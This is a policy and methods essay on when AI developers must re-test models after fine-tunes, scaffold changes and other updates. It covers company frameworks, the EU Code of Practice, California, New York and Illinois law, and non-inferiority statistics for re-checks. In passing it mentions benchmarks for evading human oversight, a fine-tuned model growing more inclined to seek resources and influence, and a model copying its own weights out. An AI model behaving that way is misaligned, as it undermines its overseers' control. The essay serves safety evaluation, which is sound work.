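The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has no fixed schedule and no compute trigger. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing report on safeguards doesn't already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
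- an agentic system that substantially advances what the best systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies
- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

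A covered deployment goes through the automated tests described earlier. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

The words "plausible chance" make the trigger depend on how far the model is from the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, an update that might add 8 points has a plausible chance of crossing it from 55% but not from 42%. The example about changed deployment conditions is also useful because it starts from the earlier evidence. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model more capable, but it invalidates arguments that relied on blocking dangerous users.

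The example about incremental updates is harder to apply because nobody can know whether an update has brought an unexpected gain without testing it. OpenAI therefore has to re-check every update that might have one, but its framework doesn't describe this re-check. Anthropic also needs a re-check to apply its "significantly more capable" test, and its rewritten policy no longer sets out a preliminary assessment. If the re-check is too small or measures the wrong skills, the full evaluation may never start.

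OpenAI's list also leaves a gap for updates that weaken refusals without making the model more capable, because these aren't obviously a change in deployment conditions either. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but that evidence may appear only after release. It also expects most deployments to need little new stress-testing because they can reuse existing safeguards. That is reasonable for a separate classifier that screens answers but risky for refusal training, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken.

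In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the new version should bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and give more weight to the environments in which models operate. That last aim could make new tools and wider access a stronger trigger for a full evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still rated a model under the framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by mid-November.

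OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. Evaluating at each stage catches changes that a capability test would miss, since a model may become more dangerous just because more people can use it or because it has more access to the internet. But updating a public model doesn't move it to a new stage, so the developer still needs another rule for updates.

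### Google DeepMind, Naver, Amazon and G42

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2025, it assesses a later version again if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. The mention of new capabilities helps because a model can learn to operate laboratory equipment while its average score stays the same. An increase in performance covers the more familiar case of a model that gets better at what it could already do. Neither condition covers a change in propensity, such as when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, or when a model stops refusing requests it used to refuse.

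Naver, the South Korean internet company, kept closer to Anthropic's original rule. Its 2024 framework aims for an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold, and suggests computing power as a rough measure of performance. Anyone can check whether three months have passed, but the sixfold threshold is less clear because a model whose test score triples from 20% to 60% may have needed far more than three times the compute.

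Amazon's 2025 framework requires a new evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully enhance a model's capabilities. Because the rule depends on what an update could do, Amazon must decide whether to evaluate before it has measured any gain. A full evaluation can therefore start without waiting for a re-check to find a rise in capability, but Amazon's staff must predict which updates matter, and fine-tuning often has unexpected side effects.

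G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, starts with a preliminary evaluation and does a deeper one if the result can't rule out a dangerous ability. Under its 2025 framework, a G42 model counts as below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below it. This is a re-check that uses another company's model as the reference. It saves a smaller developer a lot of work, but it relies on the other company's evaluation and the benchmarks being sound. It works best for a general-purpose model that is well behind the leaders. A model that G42 had fine-tuned on laboratory work might score lower than the reference model on a broad biology test and still be better at the steps that matter.

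### Changes to scaffolds between evaluations

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues criticise the timing of these evaluations. They accept that developers already test models with strong scaffolds, but argue that developers mostly re-assess a model after a training event, such as a finished round of fine-tuning or a jump in effective compute, so nobody examines scaffold changes made in between.

The criticism is partly out of date. One of the texts they cite, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, has no effective-compute trigger. OpenAI's list includes agentic systems and significant new features, so it could cover a major new scaffold even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI also evaluates models at their most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available at the time, which covers some later changes in advance.

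Gradual change remains a problem. Anthropic's separate analysis applies when the company releases a more capable model, and a better version of Claude Code isn't a new model. OpenAI's list refers to significant changes, but a scaffold can improve through hundreds of small ones. Regularly scheduled evaluations will eventually measure the combined effect, provided the evaluators use the latest scaffold. OpenAI says it follows new elicitation methods and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", which leaves the timing open.

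Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest watching whether a scaffold can expand itself. For the garden-centre assistant, this would mean re-checking it when it can first save the scripts it writes, without waiting for a new model. They expect false alarms, because many new tools add little. The idea behind this trigger is still untested, but the trigger is easy to apply because a developer knows whether its product lets an agent keep new tools.

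### How outsiders grade the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to testing, such a company would score only 39%, and the median was 17%.

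These figures don't measure the triggers alone, since the criteria also cover matters such as security and audits. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a written commitment was present, which involves some subjective judgement, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises. Low marks are also partly to be expected, because a young industry is being measured against much older ones.

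Their criticism of the wording applies more directly to triggers. Many companies promise important actions only "as appropriate" or say they "may consider" them, and Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders then can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. Someone also needs the authority to exercise this discretion, but the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each.

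### Why developers prefer flexible wording

Anthropic has given the most detailed reasons for flexibility. Its best tests changed so often that asking its board to approve them in advance was impractical, and tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or raise needless alarms. Specific methods also became outdated as research advanced. Anthropic now says it can't specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would like outside bodies to judge whether each developer's arguments are adequate.

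OpenAI's reason is that it wants tests that can keep up with its frequent releases. It also bases the final decision on a judgement of all the evidence, because a faulty test may give a misleading score.

Outside reactions to Anthropic's rewrite were mixed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, considers honesty about constraints better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards flexibility as the policy's basic design principle and says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

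The developers' reasons for flexibility are stronger for the choice of tests than for the trigger. A biology test may be useless within a year, so it makes sense to leave the choice of tests open. A developer can do that and still commit to a full evaluation by a set date, or once a model scores a set number of points above the last fully evaluated one. A fixed number will sometimes require an unnecessary evaluation, and the three-month rule shows that too short an interval can make evaluations worse. But that rule was precise enough for Anthropic to report that it had missed the deadline by three days, which nobody could do with a trigger like "significantly more capable". About once a year, Anthropic has an outside party review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can check whether a Risk Report came out within six months, but the review doesn't focus on whether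 Anthropic was right to treat a new model as only slightly better than the last.

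## When law and the EU Code of Practice call for one

A developer can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but has less freedom with rules a government has passed or approved. The European Union has the most detailed rules on testing a model after a change. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover updates, though these mainly require developers to publish what they have done.

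### Two tiers of testing in the EU Code

The European rules on re-testing are in the Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties have been mandatory for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that hasn't signed must prove compliance another way. The Act as adopted in 2024 let the Commission fine providers from August 2026, but no fine for an untested update appears to have become public by December.

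The chapter covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Their developers must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of the public or important decision-makers.

Measure 1.2 creates two tiers of testing. The lower tier is "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, which need not meet Appendix 3's standards for elicitation, staff and time. Developers run them throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it runs) or affordances such as tools. Triggers based on tools and inference compute would catch changes that Anthropic's old effective-compute rule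 missed. Each developer must describe and justify its trigger points in a safety framework and send it unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The upper tier is a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", with evaluations that meet Appendix 3. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and starts again. This process is due before the model first goes on the market and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 arise.

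Lighter tests, monitoring and incidents can also trigger a full process, but the Code doesn't set a score that requires one. A series of small score increases might therefore never trigger a full process unless the developer sets its own threshold in its framework.

### Which changes require a new full process

Before release, the developer completes a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to repeat the full process and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds.

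| Ground in Measure 7.6 | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer had listed as ending its justification has occurred | The report relied on scores staying below 50%, and an outside team reaches 54% |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute | A model that could only answer questions gains a command line and a tenfold token budget |
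| The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially | A utility connects a writing assistant to the controls of a waterworks |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | A closely related model helps somebody break into a bank |
| New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, or evaluation methods have improved materially | Researchers publish a scaffold that doubles scores on the developer's hacking test |

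Post-training means any training after the initial large run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Code's examples therefore cover most changes a developer might make to a configuration, and the last example also covers improvements that outsiders discover.

The developer itself writes the conditions in the first row, because it must list in every Model Report the foreseeable circumstances in which the report's justification would no longer hold. In the earlier worked example, with a threshold of 60% and an upper bound of 42%, the developer could state that the justification fails if any version might score above 50%. The AI Office could check that number, but not a condition as vague as "if capabilities increase substantially".

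The Code doesn't define "materially", although most cases depend on it. In the same example, a developer whose fine-tune adds up to 8 points can argue that its justification still holds. If the old upper bound were 55%, the same gain could take the model over the threshold, and the justification would fail. Judging a change by its effect on the margin seems to fit the Code best, because the duty depends on whether the justification still holds. But the second row supports a stricter reading, in which a material gain in capability requires a new full process however far the model is from the threshold.

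A cautious first assessment can cover some later changes. When a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 requires it to allow for imperfect elicitation, circumvented safeguards and later improvements in capability. If the developer allowed 10 points for later improvements, an 8-point gain falls within what it has already accepted. Only 2 points then remain for further gains, so the developer has to keep track of how much of the allowance is left.

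The deadline depends on what prompted the update. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete the full process and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. In other cases, such as an incident or an outsider's new scaffold, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of its approval. The developer can send it up to 15 business days late if the developer provides an interim report and the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. This extension applies only to delivering the report, so the developer must still test a deliberate change before releasing it.

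Finishing the process first can be slow. If each evaluation takes 20 business days, a developer that treats every update as material and tests them one at a time could release about twelve a year. Reusing the parts of its earlier assessment that still apply would speed this up, but not enough for a scaffold with two releases a day. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to call a change immaterial. A re-check can support that claim if done honestly, but can make it look better founded than it is if the testing is weak. Urgent safeguard repairs should usually avoid the delay, because a stronger safeguard doesn't undermine the case for keeping the model on the market.

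Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, again on the basis of a full process. The Code makes three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report
- the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

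The exception for an unchanged model doesn't include the word "materially", so on a plain reading even a small change keeps the six-month deadline in place. A long series of minor updates would therefore eventually lead to a full assessment. If the model is unchanged, the developer can skip the scheduled update even if outsiders have found much better ways to use the model. The last ground in the table covers that case, but only if the developer keeps up with outside research.

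The AI Office should also learn of some changes before they happen, because the developer must outline in each Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities.

### The "similarly safe or safer" test

Appendix 2 of the Code describes a kind of re-check in which a developer compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The developer gains some exemptions if the new model is similarly safe or safer.

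A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full process, the developer found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its report. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out on 10 July 2025 can also serve, even if it never went through that process. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues assume that a developer knows enough about its own models, but that it knows enough about another company's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. G42's policy of comparing public benchmark scores with those of another company's model would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

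Accepting older models without a full process does limited harm when the comparison concerns capabilities, because models from before July 2025 are much weaker than today's and a new model has to score about as low as they did. The practice is more worrying for safeguards, because an old model may have had poor safeguards that nobody tested to the standards of Appendix 3.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

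- The developer can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- On relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, the new model never scores higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

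The benchmark condition can be written as

sᵢ ≤ rᵢ + e, for every benchmark i,

where sᵢ is the new model's score, rᵢ is the reference model's score and e is a small allowance for error. Because the condition applies to every benchmark separately, a lower score in chemistry can't hide a higher one in hacking, as it could in an average. The allowance is necessary because scores vary by chance. Suppose a developer tests two identical models on ten benchmarks, and each model has an even chance of scoring higher on each one. The second model would avoid outscoring the first on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰).

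The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or missing information about the reference model. This margin makes the test harder to pass, whereas e makes it easier. Suppose the new model scores one point higher, but the benchmark is so small that the true gain could be six points. The developer then has to ask whether a six-point gain would materially increase the risk, and can't just dismiss the one point as noise. The Code gives no figure for either the margin or e.

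Unlike the earlier inequality, U + D < T, this test doesn't depend on how far the reference model was from the threshold. It requires the increase, D, to be close to zero and otherwise relies on the earlier verdict. A fine-tune that adds 8 points would probably fail even if the reference model was far below the threshold, and the developer would have to argue instead that the change had not materially undermined its justification.

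A model that meets the three conditions for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. Meeting them can also exempt the developer from giving outside researchers free access after release and from publishing a summary of the Model Report. If the model meets them for every identified risk, the developer may also skip the six-monthly update. The developer must explain in its Model Report how the model meets the conditions. It must still complete a full process before releasing a material change, but a version that meets all three conditions has probably not changed materially.

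The reference model can lose its status, for example if a new scaffold shows that it was more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete whatever it had skipped. One discovery could therefore remove the exemptions for a whole family of models. Six months is a long time if the danger is real, but the developer must keep the risks acceptable in the meantime.

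Appendix 2 also doesn't clearly prevent a developer from choosing a new reference model with every release. A model that passed the test and was itself assessed with the exemptions could apparently serve as the reference for the next one. Minor gains could then add up, unless the developer compares each version with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

### A fine-tune that passes and an agent that fails

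Suppose the developer that rents its model to the garden-centre chain fully assessed it in the spring. In the summer, the developer fine-tunes the model to fill in order forms and delivery notes more accurately. In the autumn, it gives the original model a web browser, a command line, the ability to place orders and storage for the scripts it writes, and raises the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The scores in the table are invented, and a higher score means more dangerous ability.

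| Benchmark | Reference model | Order-form fine-tune | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting laboratory procedures | 41.0% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| Breaking into computers | 36.0% | 36.3% | 49.5% |
| Persuading people of false claims | 28.5% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Evading human oversight | 12.0% | 12.2% | 15.5% |

Repeated runs of the reference model vary by about half a point, so the fine-tune's two small increases are within the margin of error. The developer calculates that the true increase on any benchmark is at most 1.5 points, and its experts judge that this would not help an attacker. They also can't think of a new way for better order forms to cause a disaster. Harmless training data weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments, so the developer also repeats its stored attacks and has red-teamers try new ones. No more attacks succeed than before. The fine-tune meets all three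 conditions for each of the four dangers, so the developer can release it without a new full process.

The agent fails all three conditions. It can carry out an intrusion itself instead of only explaining one, which is a materially different way for the risk to arise. Its hacking score is 13.5 points higher, and the developer knows that the agent's affordances have changed. If the developer had used only written questions, the scores might have stayed the same, but the agent would still have failed the other two conditions. New tools and extra inference compute are also among the Code's examples of changes that can undermine a justification. The developer therefore has to complete the full process before it sells the agent. It can reuse its results on the unaided model's knowledge of biology, because the weights are the same, but it must repeat any test in which tools or long runs could help.

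### When a customer makes the change

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the garden-centre chain if it had built the same agent from the rented model. They apply to a model's provider, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification has to cause a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute as an indicator. If Cₘ is the compute used for the modification and Cₒ is the compute used to train the original model, the modifier becomes a provider if

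Cₘ > Cₒ / 3.

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold for a modifier is 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. If the model has 100 billion weights and the chain trains it three times on letters containing 5 million tokens, the fine-tuning takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The chain could use a million times as much compute and still be just under the threshold.

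Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that crosses the threshold usually takes on duties only for its own modification. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must meet all systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

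The original developer can't use this threshold to avoid re-testing its own updates. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to other companies, and that later fine-tuning by the original developer is still part of the same model's lifecycle.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate its compute before it starts, and thousands of small businesses can fine-tune a model without hiring experts in biological weapons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. But the threshold hardly accounts for scaffolds, because building one involves no training and Cₘ is zero however good the scaffold is. Adding a third to a model's training compute multiplies the total by 1.33, whereas most of the older techniques in Davidson and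 colleagues' survey improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than five.

Lawyers and the Commission differ slightly on how strict the threshold is. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case test in which using more than a third of the original compute generally creates a presumption of significant change, so a change that uses less might still count. The Commission's FAQ treats the one-third threshold more like a fixed limit. If the limit is fixed, a scaffold, which is software built around an unchanged model, could never count. Even under the case-by-case test, it is unclear whether adding a scaffold modifies the model at all.

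The Code leaves much of this problem to the original developer, which must consider the scaffolds and tools that people can reasonably be expected to use with its model and watch for material changes in how the model is used. If the chain's agent does something the developer didn't foresee, the chain may be the only company able to notice, but these rules don't require it to test for severe risks.

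### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share much of their wording. They cover "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and require the developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
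| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Duty when a developer releases a substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report before or at release | The same | The same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Meaning of "substantially modified" | Undefined; large developers explain their own approach | The same, but a state office may adopt rules | Undefined; large developers explain their own approach |
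| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Once a year |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total, so an update can bring a model under the law. If a developer spent 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations on training and another 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the limit.

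Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model is modified enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must report only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. They don't have to publish a framework, so neither the law nor a published policy defines "substantially modified" for them.

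"Substantially modified" may remain undefined for some time, because it isn't among the definitions in the law that California's Department of Technology must review for updates every year. The law applies the term to versions of a model and defines a frontier model by its training, so it is unclear whether adding a new scaffold or tool makes a substantially modified version. A developer could settle this by naming such changes in its framework. According to DLA Piper (2025), the law also doesn't define "material modification", its term for the changes to the framework itself that developers must publish and justify.

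SB 53 doesn't require a full evaluation after an update. The report it requires summarises whatever assessments the developer's framework calls for, so a company can comply by honestly reporting a short re-check. This requirement is much weaker than the European duty to finish a full process before releasing a material change.

The law does make a developer's own promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. No penalty over a model update appears to have become public by December 2026.

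When promises are enforceable, developers have another reason to make them vague. If a company promises in its framework to run a full evaluation after any 5-point gain and then doesn't, the Attorney General can prove that it broke its promise. A breach is much harder to prove if the company promised only to respond to "significant" gains.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that frameworks there must also explain when a model is modified enough to require disclosure. The state could later define how much modification is enough, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety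 and Education (RAISE)*.

The garden-centre chain would have no duties under New York's law, because companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original developer may know little about what such companies have done with its model. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor said that when a developer reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company modified, it may describe the limits of its own knowledge.

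The dates are less certain in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315. Its text requires frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 but gives no separate date for transparency reports. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the whole act as effective from 1 January 2027, which suggests that reports on modified models are due from then, but the law firm Akerman counts the reports among the core requirements that start in 2028. The difference may matter little for large developers, since California already requires the same reports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois act doesn't define "substantial" either.

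Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Every year, a large developer must hire an auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor, who can see unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could therefore discover that a company had failed to report the release of a version that met the company's own definition of "substantially modified". But the act doesn't require the auditor to test any models, and if the company's definition is vague, the auditor will have little to check releases against.

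## Designing a re-check that can detect a change

The European Code leaves developers to decide how small an increase counts as negligible and how much testing it takes to rule out a larger one. A developer should settle both before running the re-check, because someone who has already seen the scores can easily choose a tolerance that they meet.

### Choosing the measures and the tolerated increase

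The re-check should test the claims used to justify the last release. For example, it should include hacking tasks if the release relied on the claim that the model couldn't break into a company's network, and attacks on the safeguards if it relied on the claim that they would hold.

The same change can affect closely related tasks very differently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, compressed a small open model by storing each weight in 3 bits instead of 16, and had an AI judge rate its answers from 1 to 7. The average rating fell by only 0.1 on arithmetic word problems but by 1.1 on mathematics problems with several steps. A re-check that used only arithmetic word problems would have found almost no change.

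An overall score can also stay the same when a behaviour has changed. Kaplan's follow-up, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, began with a trial run on seven kinds of behaviour in a model fine-tuned on harmful advice. The overall score didn't move, although the model had become more inclined to seek resources and influence for itself. A later test with new questions confirmed that shift. A developer should therefore set a tolerance for each risk and report each result separately.

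For a dangerous capability, the tolerated increase depends on the margin between the reference model's upper bound and the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, an upper bound of 55% leaves room for an increase of less than 5 points, and one of 42% leaves room for almost 18. In the second case, a developer might still set the tolerance at 8 points, to allow for later changes and for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

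Misbehaviour has no such threshold, so the tolerance depends on how much harm each failure could do. Reynolds's imaginary law firm chooses its 3% limit on defective memos, and the confidence level it wants, before it opens the files for the final test. It also fails the assistant if the lawyers' review misses even one citation to a source that can't be found. A developer could apply the same zero-tolerance rule to some behaviour, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

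### Running the old and new configurations side by side

The developer should run the reference model again alongside the changed one, on the same tasks and with the same software, token budget and grader, because an old score may come from conditions that no longer exist. In Kaplan's follow-up, an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. That variation alone could be as large as a small tolerance. If the change is a new scaffold, only the scaffold has to differ.

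A re-check can keep its settings constant and still test more than one. The follow-up fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful answers to three-quarters of them. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned down extra resources and influence about as often as a version trained on correct advice, and the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30.4 points less often. A re-check in only the default setting would have passed a model that behaved much worse in any product that had turned reasoning off to save money. This result comes from one small model trained on answers that contained no reasoning, and the gap may differ in larger models. Still, testing both settings is worth the small extra effort to avoid missing a change this large.

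That experiment used the version trained on correct advice as its reference, to isolate the effect of the harmful answers. A developer deciding on a release should instead compare against the fully evaluated model. Training on correct advice alone lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points when it wasn't reasoning, and a comparison between two fine-tuned versions would not show this drop. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice in which each accepted version becomes a reference for later comparisons. This works for tracking quality, but it lets small increases in severe risks add up.

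The reference model should also run at least twice, because a model's answers can vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. In two runs on 40 hard problems, Kaplan's unmodified model got the same result, right or wrong, on only 31. Running the reference twice shows how much apparent change is noise and makes it less likely that one unusual run will distort every later comparison. An unusually low reference score makes every new version look more capable than it is, and an unusually high one can hide a real increase.

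Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall score less precise. Running each task several times and averaging the results avoids both problems.

The developer also needs evidence that the re-check can detect a change. Kaplan included two versions of the model that earlier tests had shown to be worse, and the method detected both. For a dangerous capability, the developer could test the reference model with a much larger token budget. If the score doesn't rise, the tasks may be unable to detect an improvement.

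### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose a developer runs the reference model and a fine-tuned version on the same 200 hacking tasks.

| | Fine-tuned version solves it | Fine-tuned version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model solves it | 58 | 8 |
| Reference model fails | 14 | 120 |

The reference model solved 66 tasks, or 33%, and the fine-tuned version solved 72, or 36%. The net rise is 6 tasks, or 3 points. To find out how precise that figure is, score each task +1 if only the new version solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the developer repeated the test with a fresh set of similar tasks, is

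SE = √[(f − d²) / n],

where f is the share of tasks whose result changed, d is the net change and n is the number of tasks. Here f is 22/200 = 0.11 and d is 0.03, so the standard error is √[(0.11 − 0.0009) / 200] = 0.023, or about 2.3 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result, from −1.6 to +7.6 points. This range includes both zero and a rise of 7 points, which would take a reference model at 55% over a threshold of 60%, so the test doesn't establish whether there was a change. Many developers would still report "no significant difference" because the interval includes zero.

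Relying on statistical significance would also let a developer pass more easily by running fewer tasks. With only 20 tasks, the standard error would be more than three times as large, and a rise of 12 points could still count as insignificant.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the change. It comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new drug isn't worse than the old one by more than an amount they fixed beforehand. For a dangerous capability, the developer assumes that the change has raised the score by at least the tolerated amount, Δ, and gives up that assumption only if the data rule it out. The test uses a one-sided 95% upper bound:

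upper bound = d + 1.645 × SE = 3 + 1.645 × 2.34 ≈ 6.8 points.

The change passes if the upper bound on the rise is below the tolerance, Δ. Here it passes with a tolerance of 8 points but not with 5, even though the measured rise was only 3. With a tolerance of 5, the developer needs more evidence. Using fewer tasks increases the standard error and raises the upper bound, so a small test is harder to pass. To decide whether the old verdict carries over, the developer adds this upper bound, as D, to the reference model's own upper bound.

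Kaplan used a two-sided version, called an equivalence test. A compressed model counted as equivalent to the original only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in ratings lay entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. Kaplan's 4-bit model met this standard and the 3-bit one did not. For a dangerous capability, only a rise can exceed the tolerance, so the one-sided test is enough to pass the model, though a large fall also needs an explanation.

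All these figures come from a paired comparison, in which both models attempt the same tasks. If the developer had only the two totals, 66 and 72 out of 200, the standard error would be 4.8 points and the upper bound 10.8. Pairing removes much of the noise because some tasks are easy for both models and others are hard for both. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it takes no extra testing, but the developer needs to keep the result for every task, not just the average.

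### How many tasks a re-check needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. If the change truly has no net effect, its one-sided form is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × f / Δ².

The 1.645 means that a change that raises the score by exactly Δ has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.84 means that a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing (80% power). The table assumes that 11% of results change, as in the example.

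| Tolerated increase | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 8 points | About 110 |
| 5 points | About 270 |
| 3 points | About 760 |
| 2 points | About 1,700 |
| 1 point | About 6,800 |

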